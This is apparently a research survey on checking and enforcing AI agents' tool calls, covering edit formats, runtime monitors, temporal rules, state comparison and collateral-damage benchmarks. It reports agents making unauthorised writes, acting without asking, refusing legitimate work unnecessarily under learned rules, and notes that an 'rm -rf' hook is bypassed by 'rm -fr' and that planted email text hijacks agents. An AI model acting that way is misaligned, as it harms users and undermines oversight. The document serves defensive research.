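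### Edits by line number and edits by content

Suppose an agent reads this settings file and wants to turn off notifications:

```
1  DEFAULT_MINUTES = 30
2  MAX_GUESTS = 50
3  NOTIFY = "all"
```

It writes an edit that replaces line 3 with `NOTIFY = "none"`. Before the harness applies the edit, the user adds `import os` at the top of the file, which moves every other line down by one. The harness replaces what is now line 3:

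```
1  import os
2  DEFAULT_MINUTES = 30
3  NOTIFY = "none"
4  NOTIFY = "all"
```

The limit on guests is gone, and notifications still go to everyone because the last assignment overrides the earlier one. The file is valid Python and the edit tool reports success.

A search-and-replace version of the same edit replaces `NOTIFY = "all"` with `NOTIFY = "none"`. The harness finds the text on line 4 and makes the right change. If the user had instead changed the setting to `"externalOnly"`, the harness would find no match and return an error, and the agent could read the file again.

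An edit that specifies a line number is location-anchored, and one that quotes the existing text is content-anchored. The harness can compare quoted text with the file, but it can only check that a line number falls within the file's length. A unified diff, which lists removed and added lines with some unchanged lines around them, is also content-anchored if the program applying it checks the removed and unchanged lines against the file.

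Althoubi expressed 640 edits to 224 Python files in different formats and simulated files that had changed since the agent read them. The simulation changed indentation and inserted or deleted lines above the target.

| Format | Applied correctly after a change | Silent failures | Silent failures, edits with several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
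| Search-and-replace, loose matching | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

After a shift of one line, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of files. Althoubi did not measure how often files shift while agents work, but agents also get line numbers wrong in unchanged files. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models struggle to give exact line numbers even when the code they read is numbered. Function names are unreliable too. In unchanged files, edits that named a function to replace hit the wrong one 12.7% of the time because several functions had the same name.

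Exact matching is only safe if the harness refuses an edit whose search text occurs more than once. When Althoubi's harness used the first match instead, 2.0% of exact edits silently went to the wrong place. After a refusal, the agent has to quote more of the surrounding text. In a comparison of edit formats, *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) traced all 11 failures of search-and-replace to search text that matched several places.

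Loose matching accepts text that is similar to the quotation, which helps when the agent gets a few characters wrong. It is dangerous in edits with several parts because each part quotes less text and is more likely to match a similar passage elsewhere. Althoubi's alternative first looks for a unique match that is exact or differs only in spacing. If there is none, it accepts a loose match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best candidate by at least 0.20. This method made one silent error in 8,320 trials, when the standard `patch` program applied part of a diff in a shifted position. But it applied only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for loose matching.

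Coding agents differ in how closely the text an edit is meant to replace must match the file. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering* (2026) and found that Claude Code and Mistral Vibe require an exact match that occurs only once. OpenCode and Hermes try nine matching methods in turn, starting with exact matching, and Gemini CLI ends a similar sequence by asking a language model to repair the failed edit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a nine-step sequence, one step of which looks for a passage with the right first and last lines. If several passages qualify, the lines in between need a similarity of only 0.3. Althoubi's method would probably refuse many of these edits as ambiguous.

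Quoting the text to be replaced uses tokens, and models often fail to reproduce it exactly. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) describes a harness that instead labels each line the agent reads with a short code computed from the line's content. The agent might ask to replace line "3:f1", and the harness rejects the edit if line 3 no longer has that code. In a test with 16 models on small bug fixes, this matched or beat search-and-replace for most of them. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs when it had to write patches and 68.3% with the labels. The programmer antirez uses a similar four-character label in an agent for models that run locally, mainly to save tokens. A short label can match the wrong line by chance, and a label based only on content can't distinguish identical lines, such as repeated closing brackets.

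### Blocking, warning and crashing

When a check finds a problem, the harness can block the action or let it run with a warning. Althoubi suggests blocking on syntax errors and missing programs, and only warning about suspicious flags. This would block half of the invalid commands in the test and attach a warning to 7.0% of the valid ones. Althoubi says this approach cannot wrongly block a command, but also lists exceptions. `bash -n` rejects command fragments, and `which` misses aliases, shell functions and programs that became available during the session. The harness should abstain in those cases.

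Althoubi's study doesn't show whether such checks help agents finish their work, because the errors were artificial and the only output from a real model was 42 commands and nine edits, all valid. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested blocking actions in a simulated airline's customer service, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. One of its four rules reads the booking from the database and blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance allow it. Another requires the agent to have read a record before changing it, which a harness can check only if it keeps a history of earlier actions.

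The rules raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the cancellation rule, which blocked 161 calls in an audit, all correctly. The baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of them correctly. Blocking a wrong action doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the right one. In one task, a rule repeatedly blocked the agent, which never completed the request. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, extra rules brought no improvement.

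If a check crashes, the harness must either let the action run (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Reddy and colleagues' harness fails open so that a bug in a rule doesn't block correct calls. In an earlier version of Anthropic's toolkit, a hook could block a call only by exiting with code 2, so a hook that crashed with code 1 let the call run. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* now includes a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails, but if a hook called over HTTP fails, the default is still to continue.

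*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) advises operators to fail closed wherever they enforce a rule, and to monitor how many calls go through without a decision. Failing closed is the better choice for actions that are hard to undo. If the check crashes, the agent stops and somebody is likely to notice, whereas an agent whose check fails open keeps working without the protection. Failing open makes more sense for checks that only produce warnings.

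A working check may also test too little. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. The program had checks before and after the call at 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers derived from the call's purpose. Codewhale, a coding agent, checked whether a model's reply contained code to run but not whether anyone had approved running it.

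### When the state has changed since the agent read it

An action that was right when the agent chose it can be wrong by the time it runs, because a person or another agent has changed something in between. A common safeguard in databases is a version number that goes up whenever a record changes. The harness saves the version number when the agent reads the record and compares it with the current one when the agent tries to write. If the two differ, the harness blocks the write.

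However, many changes make no difference to the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot because it has passed validation. The promotion becomes unsafe if a later validation fails, but it is still fine if an audit process updates its own field in the record. The version number goes up in both cases. They compared three checks on 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database.

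| Check | When it blocks | Harmless changes it blocked | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global version | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Record version | The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions | A stated condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. The global version is especially impractical in a busy system. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that this version would cancel a command to resume a production line whenever any sensor reported a new value.

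The 80% is the record-version check's false alarm rate on harmless changes. It doesn't measure how often stale readings are harmless in practice, because Zheng and colleagues chose to test equal numbers of harmless and harmful changes. They also ran timed tests in which sixteen programs changed records while agents worked. The check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were set to be harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. How much work the check interrupts therefore depends mostly on what other changes are being made to the records.

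A version check can catch changes that nobody thought to write a condition for. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards outside their stated conditions, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The conditions check let all five through, while the record-version check stopped the three that altered the record. The other two involved changes in other tables. In one, a job had started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete. Searching for such dependencies before the deletion worked if the job had already registered its use of the file, but failed if the job was still registering. Only making the agent and the job wait for the same lock solved the problem.

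The harness should record the version itself. When the check used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version. The check and the write must also be a single database operation. When the harness checked and wrote separately, a change timed to fall between the two steps led to as many unsafe writes as having no check, although this happened in at most 0.2% of attempts in the timed runs.

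The message an agent receives after the harness blocks a write also affects whether it tries the unsafe write again. Small models did so 48.2% of the time when the harness reported only that the version had changed and returned a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the harness named the failed condition and gave the current value.

A harness can reduce false alarms about outdated file contents by tracking which lines the agent read. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) treat a reading as stale only if a later change overlaps those lines (*When Agent Context Goes Stale*). This rule could miss a change to a function that the lines depend on. They also tested the effect of leaving old text in the prompt, using 40 questions about files that changed just after the agent read them. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, answered 37.5–60% correctly with the old text, and 57.5–77.5%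 when an alert told them the file had changed. All three answered every question correctly when the harness either updated the text or removed it and made the agent read the file again.

These methods work only if the harness knows what the agent's decision was based on. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes this as the hard part for language models, since an order may depend on a price quote that the agent read five turns earlier. Harnesses don't always track even basic facts. According to its description, OpenCode's edit tool returns an error if the agent has not read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that records what the agent has read.

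### Intent and evasion

Checking that an action can run as written does not show that it is what the user wanted. For example, `rm -r reports` is valid even if the user asked the agent to delete the drafts, and an edit can match the right text but replace it with a bug. Checks against stated conditions can catch some of these mistakes, but they only cover requirements that somebody has written down.

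Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check. An example hook in Anthropic's documentation blocks commands that contain "rm -rf". The command `rm -fr` does the same thing and gets past the hook, although the harness's normal permission rules still apply. An agent could write `rm -fr` without trying to evade the hook, and one determined to delete the files could put the deletion in a script and run that. Anthropic recommends its permission system over hooks for strict rules. For agents that might try to evade the checks, Althoubi recommends a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach.

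## Rules that hold over a whole run

The same deletion can be correct in one run and wrong in another because the user approved it only in the first. To tell the two apart, a validator needs a record of what happened earlier in the run. Rules that apply to a whole run include invariants and rules about the order of actions. A monitor is a program that reads a run's events one by one and reports when a rule is broken.

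### One rule, step by step

Take the rule "no deletion without earlier approval of that object". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, express such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for statements about events, the objects they involve and the times between them. In this notation the rule is

□ ∀o ( delete(o) → ◆ approve(o) )

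The box means "at every point in the run", ∀o means "for every object o", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point". Whenever the agent deletes an object, the user must already have approved deleting that object.

A monitor for this rule doesn't need to reread the whole run at every call. It only has to keep a list of approved objects. Suppose a user has asked an agent to clear out old drafts:

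| Call | Event | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the files in "drafts" | None | Nothing | Allowed |
| 2. Ask the user about deleting a.txt; the user agrees | approve(a.txt) | a.txt | Allowed |
| 3. Delete a.txt | delete(a.txt) | a.txt | Allowed |
| 4. Read b.txt | None | a.txt | Allowed |
| 5. Delete b.txt | delete(b.txt) | a.txt | Violation |

If the monitor runs before each call, the harness can block the fifth one.

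A rule that required only some approval earlier in the run would let the fifth call through. The formula above also has a gap. An approval never expires, so the agent could create a new a.txt next month and delete it under the old approval. A time limit on the diamond closes this gap. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent, and tested it on logs they had made up. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after.

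Other rules require something to happen later, such as "after writing a file, read it back". The monitor can't report a violation while the run continues, because the agent may still comply. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles each rule into a finite-state machine whose four verdicts are permanently satisfied, satisfied so far, violated so far and permanently violated. The monitor blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. A read-back that is still missing when the run ends counts as a failure. A monitor can therefore prevent a forbidden deletion, but it can't make the agent perform a missing read. At most, the harness can refuse the agent's final message until the agent has read the file back.

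### Four designs for enforcement

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules, described by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Their example covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent transfers money, the harness runs a test that looks up the recipient. It asks the user to confirm the transfer unless the recipient is a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider. The language has no equivalent of the diamond, so a developer would have to implement the approval rule with a test that keeps its own list of approvals.

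Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings, and its checks took milliseconds. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. It also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks and every traffic violation by a self-driving system in the tested scenarios.

Agent-C, introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025), intervenes while the model is still writing a call. One of its rules allows an agent to look up an order only if the agent has already identified the customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rule and the history of calls into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. If the proposed call would break the rule,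 Agent-C backtracks to an earlier point in the text, makes the rejected choice less likely and lets the model continue from there. This works like constrained decoding, except that the permitted outputs depend on the history of the run. This method requires token probabilities that commercial providers don't expose, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and requests another.

Rules in Agent-C can also query the database. For example, a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the calls so far may not show how the customer paid.

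Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.8% without protection, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports lower figures (66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%) but similar gains. Conformance is perfect by design, since the harness never executes a call that breaks a stated rule. The result shows that the enforcement works, but the stated rules may not cover the whole policy.

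*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a state machine in which each transition is a tool call with a condition attached, so it can branch on results the agent has not seen yet. One plan for cancelling a flight reservation looks up the booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. It omits a check that the airline's policy requires, whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Dafny, an automated program verifier, examines every path through the plan and finds that the agent could cancel without this check, so the planner has to repair the plan.

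Dafny also uses a contract for each tool. It checks whether every call in the plan meets the tool's precondition, and assumes the tool's postcondition when checking later steps. It rejects plans that can reach a state with no permitted move.

The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each call against the rules and the history before the call runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can choose another way forward. If a tool returns something that violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

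He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations. The tasks came from the airline and shop in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the shop tasks with Soteria and 53.5% without protection, or 46.5% if runs with a violation don't count.

On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30.2% to 18.6%, though the unprotected agent completed only 11.6% without a violation. An operator who cares little about the rules would prefer the unprotected agent. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan every time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

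Agent Behavioral Contracts set hard and soft constraints, state a probability of satisfying them, and allow some violations. If a contract has five soft constraints, a tolerance of 0.2 and a recovery window of two steps, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two at step 6, it must return to at most one by step 8. The contract can also specify a corrective action for each soft constraint.

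According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the contract's evaluator is stateless, so it judges each step from the current state and action alone. To enforce the approval rule, the harness would therefore have to store the list of approved objects in the state.

The original *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) proves that if an agent drifts from its contract at rate α and recovers at a higher rate γ, the expected drift is at most α/γ. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, its software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session. That count doesn't show how many violations the software missed or how many detections were false alarms.

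| Design | What goes in | What the software decides | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The next event and the developer's tests | Whether a rule's condition holds | The harness asks the user, stops the agent, runs another action or has the model reconsider |
| Agent-C | A call being written, the history and the database | Whether the call would break a rule | The model goes back and writes a different call |
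| Soteria | A whole plan, then each call with the history | Whether any path, and later any call, would break a rule | The planner repairs the plan, or the harness blocks the call and shows the remaining steps |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | The current state and action | What share of the hard and soft constraints hold | A hard violation is a breach; a soft one starts a recovery |

### A comparison on the same tasks

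He and colleagues ran three of these designs on the same 50 airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without a violation, followed in brackets by the percentage of all runs that had no violation.

| Model | No protection | AgentSpec | Agent Behavioral Contracts | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 (64) | 50 (84) | 48 (90) | 60 (100) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (58) | 36 (76) | 26 (54) | 62 (100) |
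| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 (58) | 26 (62) | 22 (52) | 70 (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 (82) | 56 (86) | 50 (84) | 88 (100) |

One task is worth two points, so many of the differences between the first three columns amount to only a few tasks. Soteria's lead is much larger, but the comparison favours it because its developers ran the test and counted violations of the same rules that Soteria enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

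Most of the improvement came when He and colleagues added the monitor. Gemini's success rate was 32% with an unverified plan, 38% after adding verification and reusable sub-plans, and 62% after also adding the monitor. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so it's unclear how much the plan helps an agent recover from a blocked call.

Other agents have done much worse after blocked calls. Dantas and colleagues report a τ-bench study in which the harness blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They note that no one has replicated this result. Agent-C and Soteria may have done better because both help the agent find a permitted alternative after a rejection.

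### Where the rules come from

Developers can write rules by hand or have a model draft them. For Soteria, a model drafted rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. The researchers then went through the policy clause by clause to check that the rules covered every enforceable requirement on actions that change data. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

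The human check matters because models often mistranslate requirements. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Models did better at writing AgentSpec rules, which are simpler. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for the robot tasks, about 96% of the alarms were justified, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

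*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's system prompt and uses language models to judge finished runs against them. For an airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its actions. In one run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent cancelled the right ones and got a perfect score from τ²-bench. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the airline's instructions forbid, and the agent's remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flagged that the agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That requirement came from a plan a model had predicted for the task, not from the airline's instructions. Someone still has to decide which of these rules are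 important enough to block an action.

Policy documents don't cover what a particular user wants. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives rules from the user's instruction. A model first turns the instruction into a goal with constraints, written in the logic programming language Prolog. A second model call breaks the goal into steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Before each action, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established the action's precondition. It also blocks the final answer until the last step's postcondition has been recorded.

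One example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000". The plan has two steps, checking the balance and making the transfer, and the transfer's precondition is that the balance is known. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the verifier prompts it to check the balance. But the precondition doesn't require the balance to exceed $1,000, because the model recorded that threshold in the goal and left it out of the steps. With a balance of $600, the transfer would still satisfy the rule, and only the confirmation that RefineAct requires before a transfer could stop it.

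Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Failures remained most common in tasks with smart-home and other connected devices (48%) and in finance (47%). The average time per task rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

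The verifier approved 50.7% of the 1,081 proposed actions outright and sent 27.0% back for revision, mostly because a precondition was missing or the agent tried to finish too early. The agent produced an acceptable action within three attempts in 68% of the cases sent back. Another 21.4% needed the user's confirmation, and RefineAct inserted an approval for that one call into the run. The test therefore doesn't show how often a real user would refuse, or stop reading the requests. Some of the improvement may have come from the plans themselves, because o1 wrote them and is a stronger model than the agent's GPT-4o-mini.

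### Learning rules from recorded runs

Developers can also look for rules in records of past runs. The classic tool for this is Daikon (Ernst and colleagues, 2007), which works on ordinary programs. Daikon records the values of variables whenever a function starts or returns. It generates many candidate invariants by filling in templates, such as "x is never zero", "x is at most y" and "this list is sorted", with the recorded variables. It then discards every candidate that a record contradicts, drops those that could easily have held by chance, and reports the rest as likely invariants.

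Suppose a developer applies the same method to three correct runs in which an agent refunded $20, $45 and $80, each time after looking up the order. The candidate rule "the refund is at most $50" fails on the third run. Two rules that hold in all three are "the lookup comes before the refund" and "the refund is at most $80". The shop's policy requires the first, but the second holds only because the sample happened to contain no larger refund. Nothing in the three runs distinguishes the two rules, and a monitor that enforced both would block a legitimate refund of $120.

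More runs eliminate more false rules, but slowly. If a fraction q of correct runs break a candidate rule, the rule survives n independent runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If 1% of correct runs break each of 1,000 candidate rules, about 370 of the rules would remain after 100 runs and about 50 after 300. Even a very large sample won't help if all the runs come from a period when nobody returned anything expensive. Mistakes in the sample can also eliminate valid rules. If the agent skipped the lookup in one recorded run, Daikon's method would discard the rule that requires it.

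*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls. In one example, a clinic's agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then recommends departments. A run that recommends a department before looking up the keywords counts as abnormal because no normal run did so. A patient with ankle pain and psychological complaints may be sent to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. TraceAegis accepts either order only after it has seen both.

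Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested it in a healthcare and a procurement setting, each with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are justified with the share of abnormal runs caught, were 0.93 and 0.96. An agent whose users keep making new kinds of request would produce many more unfamiliar but harmless orders.

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) instead learns rules for coding agents from their failures. It condenses 461 recorded runs in which a coding agent did something wrong into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, if a test reveals a bug, the agent should fix the code and not change the test, unless the task is to correct the test. The agent loads relevant rules into its prompt as instructions, and no monitor enforces them.

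Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each task three times in each condition. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among legitimate steps.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
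| The agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work without need | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly helped and added only 2.5% overhead per run, but they also made the agent refuse work it could have done. The rise in these unnecessary refusals was statistically significant, though the drop in completed legitimate work could have been due to chance. The way the rules were learned may explain the refusals. Daikon discards a candidate rule when a correct run contradicts it, but Dai and Wang built their rules only from failed runs, so they had no successful runs that could have exposed an overly broad rule.

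The results may differ somewhat in ordinary use, because every task contained a trap and all the runs used the same code repository. The three reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, because the instructions appeared in the record.

### Five general rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work on runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, spending money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. They replayed the recordings through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent.

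Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in, for example, an email can make an agent do something harmful. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which are built from calls that look harmless individually.

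The false alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to select runs for human review. Detection and false alarm rates also varied a lot between settings. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

The rules performed this way because the recordings contain no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve a proposed action. The condition "approved earlier" is always false, so the rule flags every payment, deletion or outgoing message. A list of keywords would have given the same results. In banking, both the legitimate tasks and the attacks usually involve a payment, so the rule flags almost everything. The recordings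 also contain no times, so they could not be used to test rules with time limits.

The monitor was more reliable than the step that turns tool calls into events like "approve" and "delete". Two other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks in STAC. An early version of the conversion step treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated Slack tools. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Across four ways of sorting tools into types, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

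Rules that use information the recordings do contain worked better. In one legitimate banking run, the agent reads an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier who appears in them. In an attacked run it makes the same three calls, but the account it pays appears only in the text of an email. A rule can tell these apart by flagging a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule and a similar one for email recipients, each on its own:

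| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any outgoing message or file | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The last column covers only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the more specific banking rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

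Some failures don't show up in the order of calls. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as bad advice or leaked private information, which a monitor can't detect without judging the content of the text.

Approvals can be easy to record. In τ-bench, the policy requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and customers write about seven messages per run. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they could not use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. They propose that future benchmarks give the user a turn to approve actions and record who approved what and when.

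## Checking the state after an action, and undoing it

An action that passed every earlier check can still have the wrong effect. The tool may do more than its description suggests, or the user may have approved a call without noticing a wrong setting. To find out, the harness has to check the system's state after the action runs. If something is wrong, it can sometimes restore the earlier state.

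### Comparing the state before and after

The harness records the state of the system in a snapshot, runs the action, takes a second snapshot and lists the differences. It then compares them with two lists: the changes the action had to make and the changes it was allowed to make. The action passes if

R ⊆ D and D ⊆ P,

where D is the set of actual changes, R the required changes, P the permitted ones, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first condition fails if a required change is missing, and the second fails if there is an extra change.

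Suppose an agent has to cancel the planning meeting on Wednesday 9 December, and the two snapshots differ in three places:

| Difference | Required? | Permitted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 December meeting is now cancelled | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| The same meeting has a new "last modified" time | No | Yes | Harmless |
| The 16 December meeting is now cancelled | No | No | Extra change |

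The list of required changes is usually short and follows from the request. The list of permitted changes is harder to write because it has to cover everything else in the system. Calendars and databases automatically update timestamps, version numbers and counters. If the list omits these, the check raises a false alarm on every action. If the list permits any change to the planning meeting, the check misses an altered guest list. Other people may also edit the calendar between the two snapshots, which adds differences that the agent didn't cause. For code, existing tests that passed before a change and should still pass after it can replace this list.

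Several benchmarks grade agents by the state they leave behind. τ-bench (2024) checks the final contents of a database. AppWorld (2024), which simulates everyday apps, accepts any route to the right result but also tests for changes the task didn't call for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test environment that builds on both. Its 507 tasks, in areas such as retail, insurance and staff support, each have a required final state. A run passes only if every check passes, and the checks reject wrong, missing and extra effects. For example, when an employee asks to enrol in the remaining onboarding courses, the agent fails if it enrols them twice in one course or closes the ticket too early.

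Claude Opus 5, the best of 18 models, passed 66.5% of attempts. Many failed runs made valid calls that changed something and then ended normally, so a successful call or a clean finish is not good evidence that the work is right. The databases behind these tasks hold only 72 to 231 rows each, so it is easy to compare them in full. A company's live database is much larger and changes constantly, so a harness there would have to choose which records to compare.

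### Collateral damage

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026), measures how often agents change things nobody asked them to change. It compares the agent's writes, meaning successful calls that change something, with the writes the task authorises:

collateral damage = writes made − (writes authorised + bookkeeping).

The subtraction is between sets, so it leaves a list of specific unauthorised writes. The only bookkeeping the benchmark permits is marking an email as read when the agent also handles it, such as by replying or forwarding.

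One of the benchmark's illustrations is a task to cancel the 9 December occurrence of a recurring meeting, which would authorise only that one write. Suppose the agent reads the calendar, cancels that occurrence and then cancels the whole series. The scoring program ignores the read and replays the two writes on a copy of the original calendar. The 9 December meeting is cancelled in the copy, so the agent has reached the goal. The program then removes the authorised write from the list and records the remaining write, the series cancellation, as collateral damage. A separate label records whether anybody outside the organisation could see the unauthorised write.

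Comparing writes also catches damage that doesn't show in the final state, such as a series that the agent deleted and then re-created. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends checking the history of effects because the final state can be correct even if the agent took an extra irreversible action. Snapshots are still necessary for tools such as a shell, because one command can change many files that aren't named in the call.

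The benchmark has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each of 11 models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

| Outcome | All tasks | Without ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| Made an unauthorised write | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Made an unauthorised write, among runs that reached the goal | 12.8% | 4.1% |

The 12.8% is misleading on its own. In 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and the agent should ask before it changes anything. These tasks have no goal condition, so all 495 runs on them count as having reached the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that reached the goal with an unauthorised write. The 4.1% is a better estimate of how often an agent does the requested job and also something else. A separate problem is that the agent acted without asking in 38.8% of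 the runs on ambiguous tasks, despite instructions to ask.

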